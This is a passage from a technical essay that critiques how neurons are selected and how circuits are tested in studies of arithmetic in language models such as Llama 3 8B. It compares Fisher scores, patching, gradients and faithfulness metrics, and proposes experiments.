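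When Baeumel and colleagues extended the units, tens and hundreds patches from layer 24 to layer 28, the effects hardly changed, although the extension added more high-scoring neurons. This doesn't show that the added neurons are unused. They get their input from a residual stream that the earlier patch has already altered, so their activations may have moved most of the way to the source values without being patched. Overwriting them would then do little even if the answer passes through them.

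A researcher also can't just patch each member of a group separately and discard those without an effect. In Shilov and colleagues' group of six neurons for words after "an", removing any one barely changed the predictions, so this test would have discarded all six. But removing the two in layers 5 and 14 together raised the KL divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raised it to 2.20. To measure a neuron's contribution to such a group, a researcher has to remove it from many different subsets of the group and average the results.

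### Neurons that predict the rank of elliptic curves

Individual neurons with high Fisher scores are easier to examine in a much smaller network. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters to predict whether an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, has rank 0 or 1. The rank is roughly the number of independent families of solutions in fractions. The network receives 128 numbers, most of them derived from counting the curve's solutions modulo primes, and is right about 99% of the time. Its second layer has only 512 MLP neurons, and their outputs go almost directly to the decision, though the network is not a language model and does no addition of the kind studied here.

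Konda divides the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two ranks by its typical standard deviation within a rank. With two classes of equal size, squaring this number and dividing by four gives the Fisher score used for digits, so both measures put neurons in the same order. A linear classifier trained on the 20 highest-scoring neurons separated the ranks with an AUROC of 0.992.

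Konda also calculated each neuron's readout weight, the amount by which one unit of activation moves the decision towards rank 0. The ten neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, all fell outside the top 100 by Fisher score. This doesn't show that the Fisher score missed the layer's most influential neurons, because a readout weight is only the slope from the table above, and a neuron also needs an activation that differs between the ranks. The five neurons with the largest weights, taken together, distinguished the ranks no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.501 to 0.507. Their activations may be constant, or they may be inactive on nearly all curves. Konda didn't ablate them, so their effect is unknown.

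Adding the sixth neuron on that list, number 199, raised the AUROC from chance to 0.883, so it must separate the ranks fairly well by itself. If its activations were normally distributed with equal variances, that AUROC would correspond to a Fisher score of about 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6 that Baeumel and colleagues used for the units. The neuron misses the top 100 only because so many others score higher. Whether a neuron is selected can therefore depend on whether the method takes the top-scoring neurons or all neurons above a threshold.

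The 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores influence the decision as a group. On average, they push it towards rank 0 by 9.71 on curves of rank 0 and by only 1.19 on curves of rank 1. Konda also learned something about what the network computes from the top-scoring neuron, whose input weights closely match those of the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula mathematicians use to estimate the rank.

However, six of the 20 neurons push the decision in the wrong direction. Three are more active on curves of rank 0 but favour rank 1, and three are more active on curves of rank 1 but favour rank 0. Konda ablated one of these, neuron 405, which is in the top 4% by Fisher score and is active mainly on curves of rank 1. Removing it moved the decision by 0.026 towards rank 1 on the curves where it is active. That would change the probability by less than one percentage point, even for a curve on which the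 network was undecided.

This is the only ablation of a neuron in the paper. Konda calls the 20 neurons sufficient because a newly trained classifier can predict the rank from them, and Baeumel and colleagues use the word in the same way. According to the abstract, the network's own weights achieve an AUROC of only 0.956 with "the same neurons". But according to the description of the method, that figure comes from the 20 neurons with the largest readout weights. The two sets can't be the same if none of the ten neurons with the largest readout weights is among the 20 that Konda calls sufficient.

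If anything, the second premise should hold better here than in arithmetic, because Konda's classes are the answers the network has to give. A digit pair is part of the question, so a neuron can track it without contributing to the result. Even in Konda's case, the group's success was a poor guide to the individual neurons in it.

### Activation scores on general text

Shilov and colleagues found that selecting neurons by activation alone worked much worse on ordinary text than using gradients. This may also count against the Fisher score, but less directly, because the Fisher score depends on how a neuron's activation varies with the digits, not just on how large it is. A neuron with a large activation on every prompt ranks high by activation, but its Fisher score is zero if the digits make no difference to it.

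The closest equivalent in that comparison is the standardized activation, which measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron. It also filters out constant activity, but it did no better. This suggests that neurons that react strongly to a prompt often don't determine the next word.

I expect the problem to be smaller in arithmetic, though the published results don't test this. At the end of an ordinary sentence, the residual stream contains information about topic, style and much else that hardly affects the next word, and a neuron may be responding to any of it. In the addition prompts, only the digits vary, and every digit matters for the answer. The Fisher score also uses labels to separate a response to the units from a response to the hundreds. Both make it more likely that a selected neuron responds to relevant information, but whether the model uses that response still depends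 on the value vector.

### When separating the classes is the whole aim

Some applications don't need the second premise. Yao and colleagues, for example, try to detect hallucinations from a language model's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream. They record these vectors at the end of the question and at the end of the answer, and remove the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's. Then they score each entry by the squared difference between its averages on hallucinated and sound answers, divided by the sum of the two variances. They keep the smallest set of entries that accounts for 90% of the total score and train a small neural network on it. Yao and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

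On trivia questions answered by Qwen3-14B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method that needs only one answer. This result does not depend on whether Qwen itself uses the selected entries. The right test of the detector is therefore how well it classifies new answers, and a high Fisher score is a sensible reason to include an entry.

Even for this purpose, items that each score highly don't always make a good set. The five layers with the highest Fisher scores, 19 to 23, gave an AUROC of 0.849, while five random layers gave 0.865 on average. With Yao and colleagues' penalty for similar layers, the method reached 0.873.

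Like other work of this kind, Baeumel and colleagues' classifier test is useful for reading a model's state but doesn't help determine whether the model uses the selected neurons to add.

### Scoring attributions instead of activations

One way to repair the inference is to test whether a neuron's estimated contribution to the output (its attribution), rather than its activation, separates the classes. Arora and colleagues did this when they looked for neurons whose attribution separates sums ending in a given digit from all others. The Fisher score can be adapted in the same way by replacing the neuron's activation on each prompt with the product of that activation and the gradient of the output measure. A completely unused neuron has a gradient of zero on every prompt, so its attribution can't separate the classes.

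Like the original score, this hybrid does not account for size. A neuron that contributes 0.001 to the logit on sums ending in 7 and nothing on other sums separates the two classes perfectly, so its AUROC is 1 and its Fisher score is infinite. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by first discarding contributions below 0.5% of the output measure. The labels are then needed only to identify what the remaining neurons contribute to.

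The output measure also has to be the same for every class, or a neuron with constant activation can appear to detect digits. For the units digit, a suitable measure would be the average logit of all three-digit numbers ending in 7 minus the average logit of all other three-digit numbers, used on every prompt.

A relay would still pass if the classes were digit pairs, but it would have a lower score with result digits as classes.

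### How to compare the rankings directly

An experiment would be a better way to settle the question, but the evidence so far comes from separate studies. Baeumel and colleagues report neither gradients nor the effects of single neurons. The groups that rank neurons by patching or gradients (Nikankin, Naganna, Du, Arora, Shilov and their colleagues) report no Fisher scores for arithmetic. A direct comparison could use the 143,360 MLP neurons in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, with separate prompts for ranking and testing.

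The researcher would rank the neurons for the units digit in two ways. The Fisher ranking would use 1,000 prompts, as before. The gradient ranking would use pairs that differ only in the units, such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 452 = 575. For this pair, the researcher would estimate how much patching each neuron raises the logit of 575 relative to that of 579. They would do the same for the other pairs and average the absolute values for each neuron. They would then rank the neurons for the tens and hundreds the same way.

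The next step is to patch the top 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 neurons per layer from each ranking, along with equally large random sets. The test pairs should differ in every column, so that unwanted changes to the other digits show up. Comparing sets of equal size avoids the choice of a threshold and shows which ranking finds the more useful neurons. It doesn't show what is wrong with the others. For that, the researcher would divide the neurons into four groups and patch each group as a whole:

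| Fisher score | Gradient estimate | If the units digit changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both rankings find contributing neurons | Both rankings are misleading |
| High | Low | The gradient misses contributing neurons | The neurons track the digits but are unused |
| Low | High | The Fisher score misses contributing neurons | The gradient overestimates their effect |
| Low | Low | Both rankings miss contributing neurons | Both are right to exclude them |

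The neurons with a high Fisher score and a low gradient estimate are the most informative, because the two methods disagree about whether these neurons take part in the addition. Patching is necessary because gradients only estimate a neuron's effect. In a study of state capitals, for example, Arora and colleagues sorted the high-attribution neurons for a question about Dallas into six clusters. Changing the activations of the cluster for the concept "state" did not change the model's top answer, although changing those of any other cluster did.

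Patching a sample of single neurons would add detail. With 250 neurons from each group and 100 pairs of prompts, this takes 100,000 runs, compared with the millions needed for all neurons. The estimated share of neurons with a clear effect in each group would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Patching whole groups is still essential, because neurons that compensate for each other would seem unused when patched alone.

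Neither ranking distinguishes a relay from a neuron that responds to the result. Stolfo and colleagues used a control for whole layers that can separate the two, with pairs of sums that have the same result, such as 347 + 231 and 342 + 236, which both equal 578. A neuron that tracks only the result has the same activation on both, so patching it changes nothing. Patching a relay for the first operand's units digit would switch the digit it carries from 7 to 2, and later layers would combine the 2 with the 1 from 231, pushing the answer towards 573. Researchers have to patch neurons for one operand at a time, because if the relays for both operands change together, the model adds 2 and 6 and still gets 8.

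## Circuit size, precision and faithfulness

Published circuits for addition in the eight-billion-parameter Llama models range from eight neurons to more than 80,000. The smallest is not necessarily the most precise, meaning the one with the largest share of neurons that contribute to the sum, because the researchers covered different numbers of layers, applied different tests and left different parts of the model running.

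| Selection method | Model | Neurons per layer | Layers | Test | Left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher score (Baeumel and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | about 8,600 (60.3%) in three circuits | 15–24 | Patch one circuit and see which digits change | Everything outside that circuit |
| Patching single neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 200 (1.4%) | 16–31 | Mean-ablate the other neurons | Six attention heads, all earlier MLPs |
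| Same, neurons common to three formats (Naganna and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | about 50 (0.3%) | 16–31 | Mean-ablate the other neurons, or only these | All attention heads, all earlier MLPs |
| Patching single neurons (Du and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 20 on average (0.14%) | 16–31 | Set these neurons to zero | Everything else |
| Subspace alignment (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 (0.2%) | 18 | Set the layer's other neurons to zero, or only these | All attention heads, all other MLPs |
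| Gradients, then grouping (Shilov and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 on average (0.03%) | 18–19 | Set the two layers' other neurons to zero, or only these | All attention heads, all other MLPs, a few "always on" neurons |

Baeumel and colleagues don't make clear whether the 60.3% refers to a single digit-position circuit or to all three together, but it almost certainly means all three. If each circuit contained 60% of a layer, the average neuron would belong to 1.8 circuits, but the paper finds the circuits largely distinct. One circuit therefore takes up about a fifth of a layer, or some 2,900 neurons. The paper reports the thresholds inconsistently, so the patched circuits may differ somewhat in size.

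### Why the table is not a ranking

The neuron counts in the table are based on different criteria. The Fisher circuits contain every neuron whose activation separates the digit pairs well enough. Nikankin and colleagues' 200 neurons per layer are roughly the fewest with which the model can still add. Feucht and colleagues' 28 are the neurons in one layer that write along 16 particular directions. The same criterion would presumably find more neurons in other layers, where the MLPs kept running during the test.

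The tests also differ in how much the rest of the network can contribute. When Baeumel and colleagues patch a circuit, the new information can reach the answer through any later neuron, including those outside the circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues ablate the neurons outside the circuit, the information can't pass through them. A circuit can therefore pass the patching test and fail the ablation test, even if all its neurons contribute.

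The neurons a circuit needs also depend on the prompts. A model adding 20 and 13, for example, needs no neurons for the hundreds digit of the result. The Fisher circuits come from three-digit sums without carries, Nikankin and colleagues' from operands up to 300, and Feucht and colleagues' from operands up to 100.

The circuit for a single sum differs from the circuit for addition in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for single prompts with circuits for whole tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the MLP neurons by a gradient-based estimate of importance and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the neurons that appeared on at least half of these lists. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons on a prompt's list belonged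 to the task's circuit.

This definition makes the task circuit small, because most neurons that matter for one prompt don't matter for most others. Each neuron in the circuit appears on at least half of the lists, so the circuit can have at most twice 3.9%, or 7.8%, as many neurons as one list. That is less than 0.8% of all MLP neurons. Yet when Li and Subramani ablated these neurons, the models lost about half of their accuracy, beyond what they lost from ablating an equally large random set.

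Still, the table makes it unlikely that the 8,600 Fisher-selected neurons, 60% of a layer, are the smallest set that can add. If 200 neurons per layer are enough for high faithfulness, the model can do without at least 8,400 of the 8,600, or about 98%, as long as those 200 keep working. The 8,400 may still have an effect, since some may duplicate what the 200 do and others may matter for larger numbers than Nikankin and colleagues tested.

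### Large sets pass patching tests easily

Unused neurons don't weaken a patch, so a circuit can pass a patching test no matter how large it is. The clearest case is Gemma 2's hundreds circuit, which takes up most of each layer. Baeumel and colleagues call the patch "highly invasive", and patching nearly any set of neurons that large would also change the answer.

A large set of neurons will include many of the right ones by chance. Suppose that 100 neurons in a layer of 14,336 determine the units digit. A random set of 200 neurons would include one or two of them, a set of 2,900 about 20, and a set covering 80% of the layer about 80. Du and colleagues' test with 320 random neurons is a good control for their circuit, but it gives little evidence of what 2,900 random neurons in every layer would do.

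The digit experiments are somewhat harder to pass than this suggests, because the patch has to change one digit and leave the other two alone. If the units circuit included many neurons that set the tens digit, the tens digit would change too. The test therefore limits how many neurons from the wrong column a circuit can contain, but not how many unused neurons.

To test a circuit's size, a researcher has to remove neurons and repeat the patch. If patching only 200 of the units circuit's 2,900 neurons per layer still changes the units digit, those 200 are enough. If the effect weakens steadily with each removal, the circuit is large.

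### What a higher Fisher threshold trades away

Raising the Fisher threshold is one way of removing members, starting with those that separate the digit pairs least well. It involves a trade-off between precision and completeness, as in this invented example of a layer in which 100 neurons contribute to the units digit:

| Threshold | Neurons selected | Contributing neurons among them | Precision | Share of contributing neurons found |
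|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 88 | 2.2% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 75 | 3.0% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 40% |

The highest threshold gives the most precise circuit, but patching that circuit would have the weakest effect because it would leave 60 contributing neurons unchanged. A researcher who chooses the threshold by effect size will therefore prefer a large circuit, unless the additional neurons disturb the other digits.

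Baeumel and colleagues' chosen thresholds suggest that a cut-off can both exclude useful neurons and include harmful ones. For addition in Llama 3 8B with a varying second operand, the patch has the largest effect at a threshold of 0.6 for the units and 0.9 for the hundreds. Raising the units threshold above 0.6 weakens the patch, so some neurons with scores between 0.6 and 1.0 must contribute. Lowering the hundreds threshold below 0.9 also weakens the patch, although it only adds neurons, so some of the added ones must work against the intended answer. The best threshold also varies in OLMo 2, from 0.4 for the units in addition to 0.9 for the tens in subtraction.

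A higher threshold also makes the circuits overlap less. Baeumel and colleagues report less than 2% overlap at thresholds of 0.7 and above, but their units and tens circuits with the strongest effects for addition in Llama 3 8B have lower thresholds.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

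- the level of detail, such as whole MLP layers or single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths through the network
- the value that replaces the original activation
- the token positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. They also found that small changes in these choices can alter a circuit's score considerably. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

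Nikankin and colleagues average over all four operators, so their replacement values don't indicate whether the current problem is an addition or a division, and the circuit has to supply that information itself. Averages over addition prompts alone would already contain it, and a smaller circuit might then be enough. Neither choice is wrong, but averaging over addition prompts tests a circuit for adding, while averaging over all four operators tests a circuit that also has to recognize the problem as addition.

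A circuit can work with one kind of replacement value and fail with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds circuits of connections and tests them by replacing the other connections' activations with those from a corrupted prompt. With averages instead, two circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still worked after a change of method generally kept most of the network. Small circuits are therefore probably the most sensitive to this choice, because more of the activations around them are artificial.

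*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying to interpret. A patch from a similar prompt preserves everything the two prompts have in common, so the circuit has less to explain.

Whether activations are replaced with zeros or averages doesn't always affect the conclusions. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments, and their overall findings held when they repeated the experiments with averages. Changing the method may alter the scores of single circuits without changing the result of a comparison across many circuits.

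### Scores above 1 and wrong answers

Faithfulness can exceed 1, even though it is described as a share, if the ablated parts of the model were reducing its preference for the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model. Relative to the baseline, the circuit preferred one continuation over another about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. This score is further from matching the full model than 0.5 would be, so a higher faithfulness score does not always mean a closer match.

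Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, show how this happens on single prompts. On one multiple-choice question, the full model gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, a difference of −0.04. On a corrupted version of the question, the difference was −0.16, and for the circuit it was 0.10. The usual formula gives the circuit a faithfulness of about 2.2, because the model's own gain over the corrupted prompt is so small. Wu and Barez propose a score that penalizes deviations in either direction:

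score = 1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted prompt|

with a minimum of 0. In the example, the circuit differs from the full model by 0.14 and the two prompts differ by only 0.12, so the score is 0.

Nikankin and colleagues divide the correct logit by the highest one, which avoids most of this problem because the ratio is at most 1 when the highest logit is positive. But the ratio can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a logit of 19.4 and a wrong number has 20, the ratio is 0.97, and with a baseline of 0.40 the faithfulness is 0.95. A circuit could score 0.95 on every prompt without solving any of them, so the share of correct answers is worth reporting alongside faithfulness.

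### What the rest of the model contributes

Naganna and colleagues ablate only late MLP neurons, but the baseline in their formula comes from a model with every attention head and MLP neuron ablated. The circuit's score therefore also includes anything the intact parts contribute.

In the earlier example, a circuit that scored 0.94 had a faithfulness of 0.90 with a baseline of 0.40. Suppose the model scores 0.60 with its attention and early layers intact but no late MLP neurons. An empty circuit would then have a faithfulness of 0.33 with the 0.40 baseline. With a baseline of 0.60, the real circuit's faithfulness would be (0.94 − 0.60) / (1.0 − 0.60) = 0.85.

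These numbers are invented, and the correction may be small in practice. Naganna and colleagues also plot the faithfulness of an equal number of random neurons, and the selected neurons score much higher. This comparison is more informative than the absolute score because both sets of neurons benefit from the same intact parts.

If the model doesn't need a layer for a given prompt, any set of neurons in that layer will appear sufficient. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that ablating nearly all of the neurons in the tested layers changes the prediction.

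### Six neurons, none of them necessary

Even with a suitable test, a circuit may not have a definite size. Shilov and colleagues' "an" community shows why. Its six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. On 100 prompts, the researchers ablated the other MLP neurons in these layers, except for four that are active on most text, and tested all 64 subsets of the six.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
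|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| All except 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The six neurons are necessary as a group, but no single one is. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 do almost as well as all six. The pair in layers 5 and 12 also comes close, even without the layer 14 neuron, which is the strongest on its own. The circuit could therefore be said to have six neurons or two, depending on the criterion.

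In a larger test on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Oddly, removing nearly all 86,016 neurons in the six layers gave a smaller divergence, 3.15. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons make words that don't fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

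Redundancy also complicates precision. If a neuron counts as contributing only when the prediction fails without it, this community has a precision of zero. A fairer definition would count a neuron if removing it from some subsets affects the prediction, but nobody can test all subsets of 200 neurons.

Attention heads show the same problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them one at a time identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75 (0.5 is chance), depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounts for what happens when other components are already missing reached 0.94 to 0.97 with all four replacement values. Changing the replacement value doesn't solve the problem, because the backups show their effect only after other heads have failed.

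Redundancy may be one reason why different methods find different circuits. Li and Subramani estimated importance with both integrated gradients and relevance patching, on the same models and prompts. The resulting neuron circuits had an average intersection over union of 0.16, which means that two circuits of equal size would share only about 28% of their neurons. If several subsets of neurons can do the same job, two quite different circuits can both be sufficient, but it is also possible that at least one of the methods is inaccurate.

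### Random sets and complements

The simplest control is a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani draw theirs from outside the circuit and match the types of component as well as the number. For neurons, it also makes sense to match the number in each layer, since a neuron in layer 18 may matter more for addition than one in layer 30. This control is impossible for the largest circuits. If a circuit contains 80% of a layer, as Gemma 2's hundreds circuit roughly does, the remaining 20% can't provide a set of the same size.

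Beating random sets is a low standard, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beats all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Random connections seldom form a working path through the network, so a circuit can beat them and still be far from complete or far too large. A harder test is to compare a task's neurons with those that matter for a related task. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own neurons hurt it much more than ablating those of another task. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with relevance patching. Most of those circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers.

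The complementary test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses it to calculate a completeness score. The test reveals backup neurons outside the circuit that a sufficiency test misses. For instance, the model still solved a quarter of the sums without Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons.

If Baeumel and colleagues' units circuit handles only the units digit, mean-ablating it should make the model lose track of that digit but still get the tens and hundreds right. On 347 + 231, the model should answer with a number from 570 to 579. If it still answers 578, other neurons can supply the units digit. If it answers something like 412, the circuit also carries information about the other columns. Nobody has published this test, although it could be run on the neurons already selected.

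### Pruning on one set of prompts, testing on another

Pruning tests whether a circuit could be smaller. A researcher removes one neuron, measures the effect, restores the neuron if the circuit fails, and moves on to the next. Without a new measurement after every removal, the researcher would discard the whole "an" community at once. The order of testing also affects which neurons remain. Testing the community's layer 14 neuron first could leave those in layers 5 and 12, while testing it last could leave those in layers 5 and 14. The final circuit fails if any single neuron is removed, but it may not be the smallest possible.

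*Circuit Condensation* suggests that such redundancy is common. The paper trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. When the task was to identify the recipient in a sentence, cutting the whole circuit reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered individually. Seven circuits were small enough to check every subset, and five of them had a smaller subset that was also faithful.

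For larger circuits, researchers can look for the smallest set of neurons that meets a fixed standard. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) rank neurons by relevance patching and take the top k, where k is the smallest number that passes two tests. Mean-ablating these neurons has to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and patching them has to produce at least half of the change that a different subject would. The researchers tested only powers of two for k and interpolated between them.

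In Pythia 1B, the circuit had 42, 21 and then 41 neurons at three points in training, while the model's accuracy remained high. Circuit size can thus change without a comparable change in behaviour. But the method would still allow a fair comparison for addition, because a researcher could rank neurons by Fisher score, patching or gradients, apply the same two tests to each ranking, and see which needs the fewest neurons.

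Any such search needs separate prompts for the final test, because a researcher who tries many subsets will find some that work by chance on the search prompts. Yao and colleagues selected neurons on 400 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 192 others. They then reduced the final circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head, and tested it on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. A digit-position circuit would need to be tested on at least new carry-free sums. Sums with carries would be a more demanding test, because the Fisher selection and most of the patching experiments used none.
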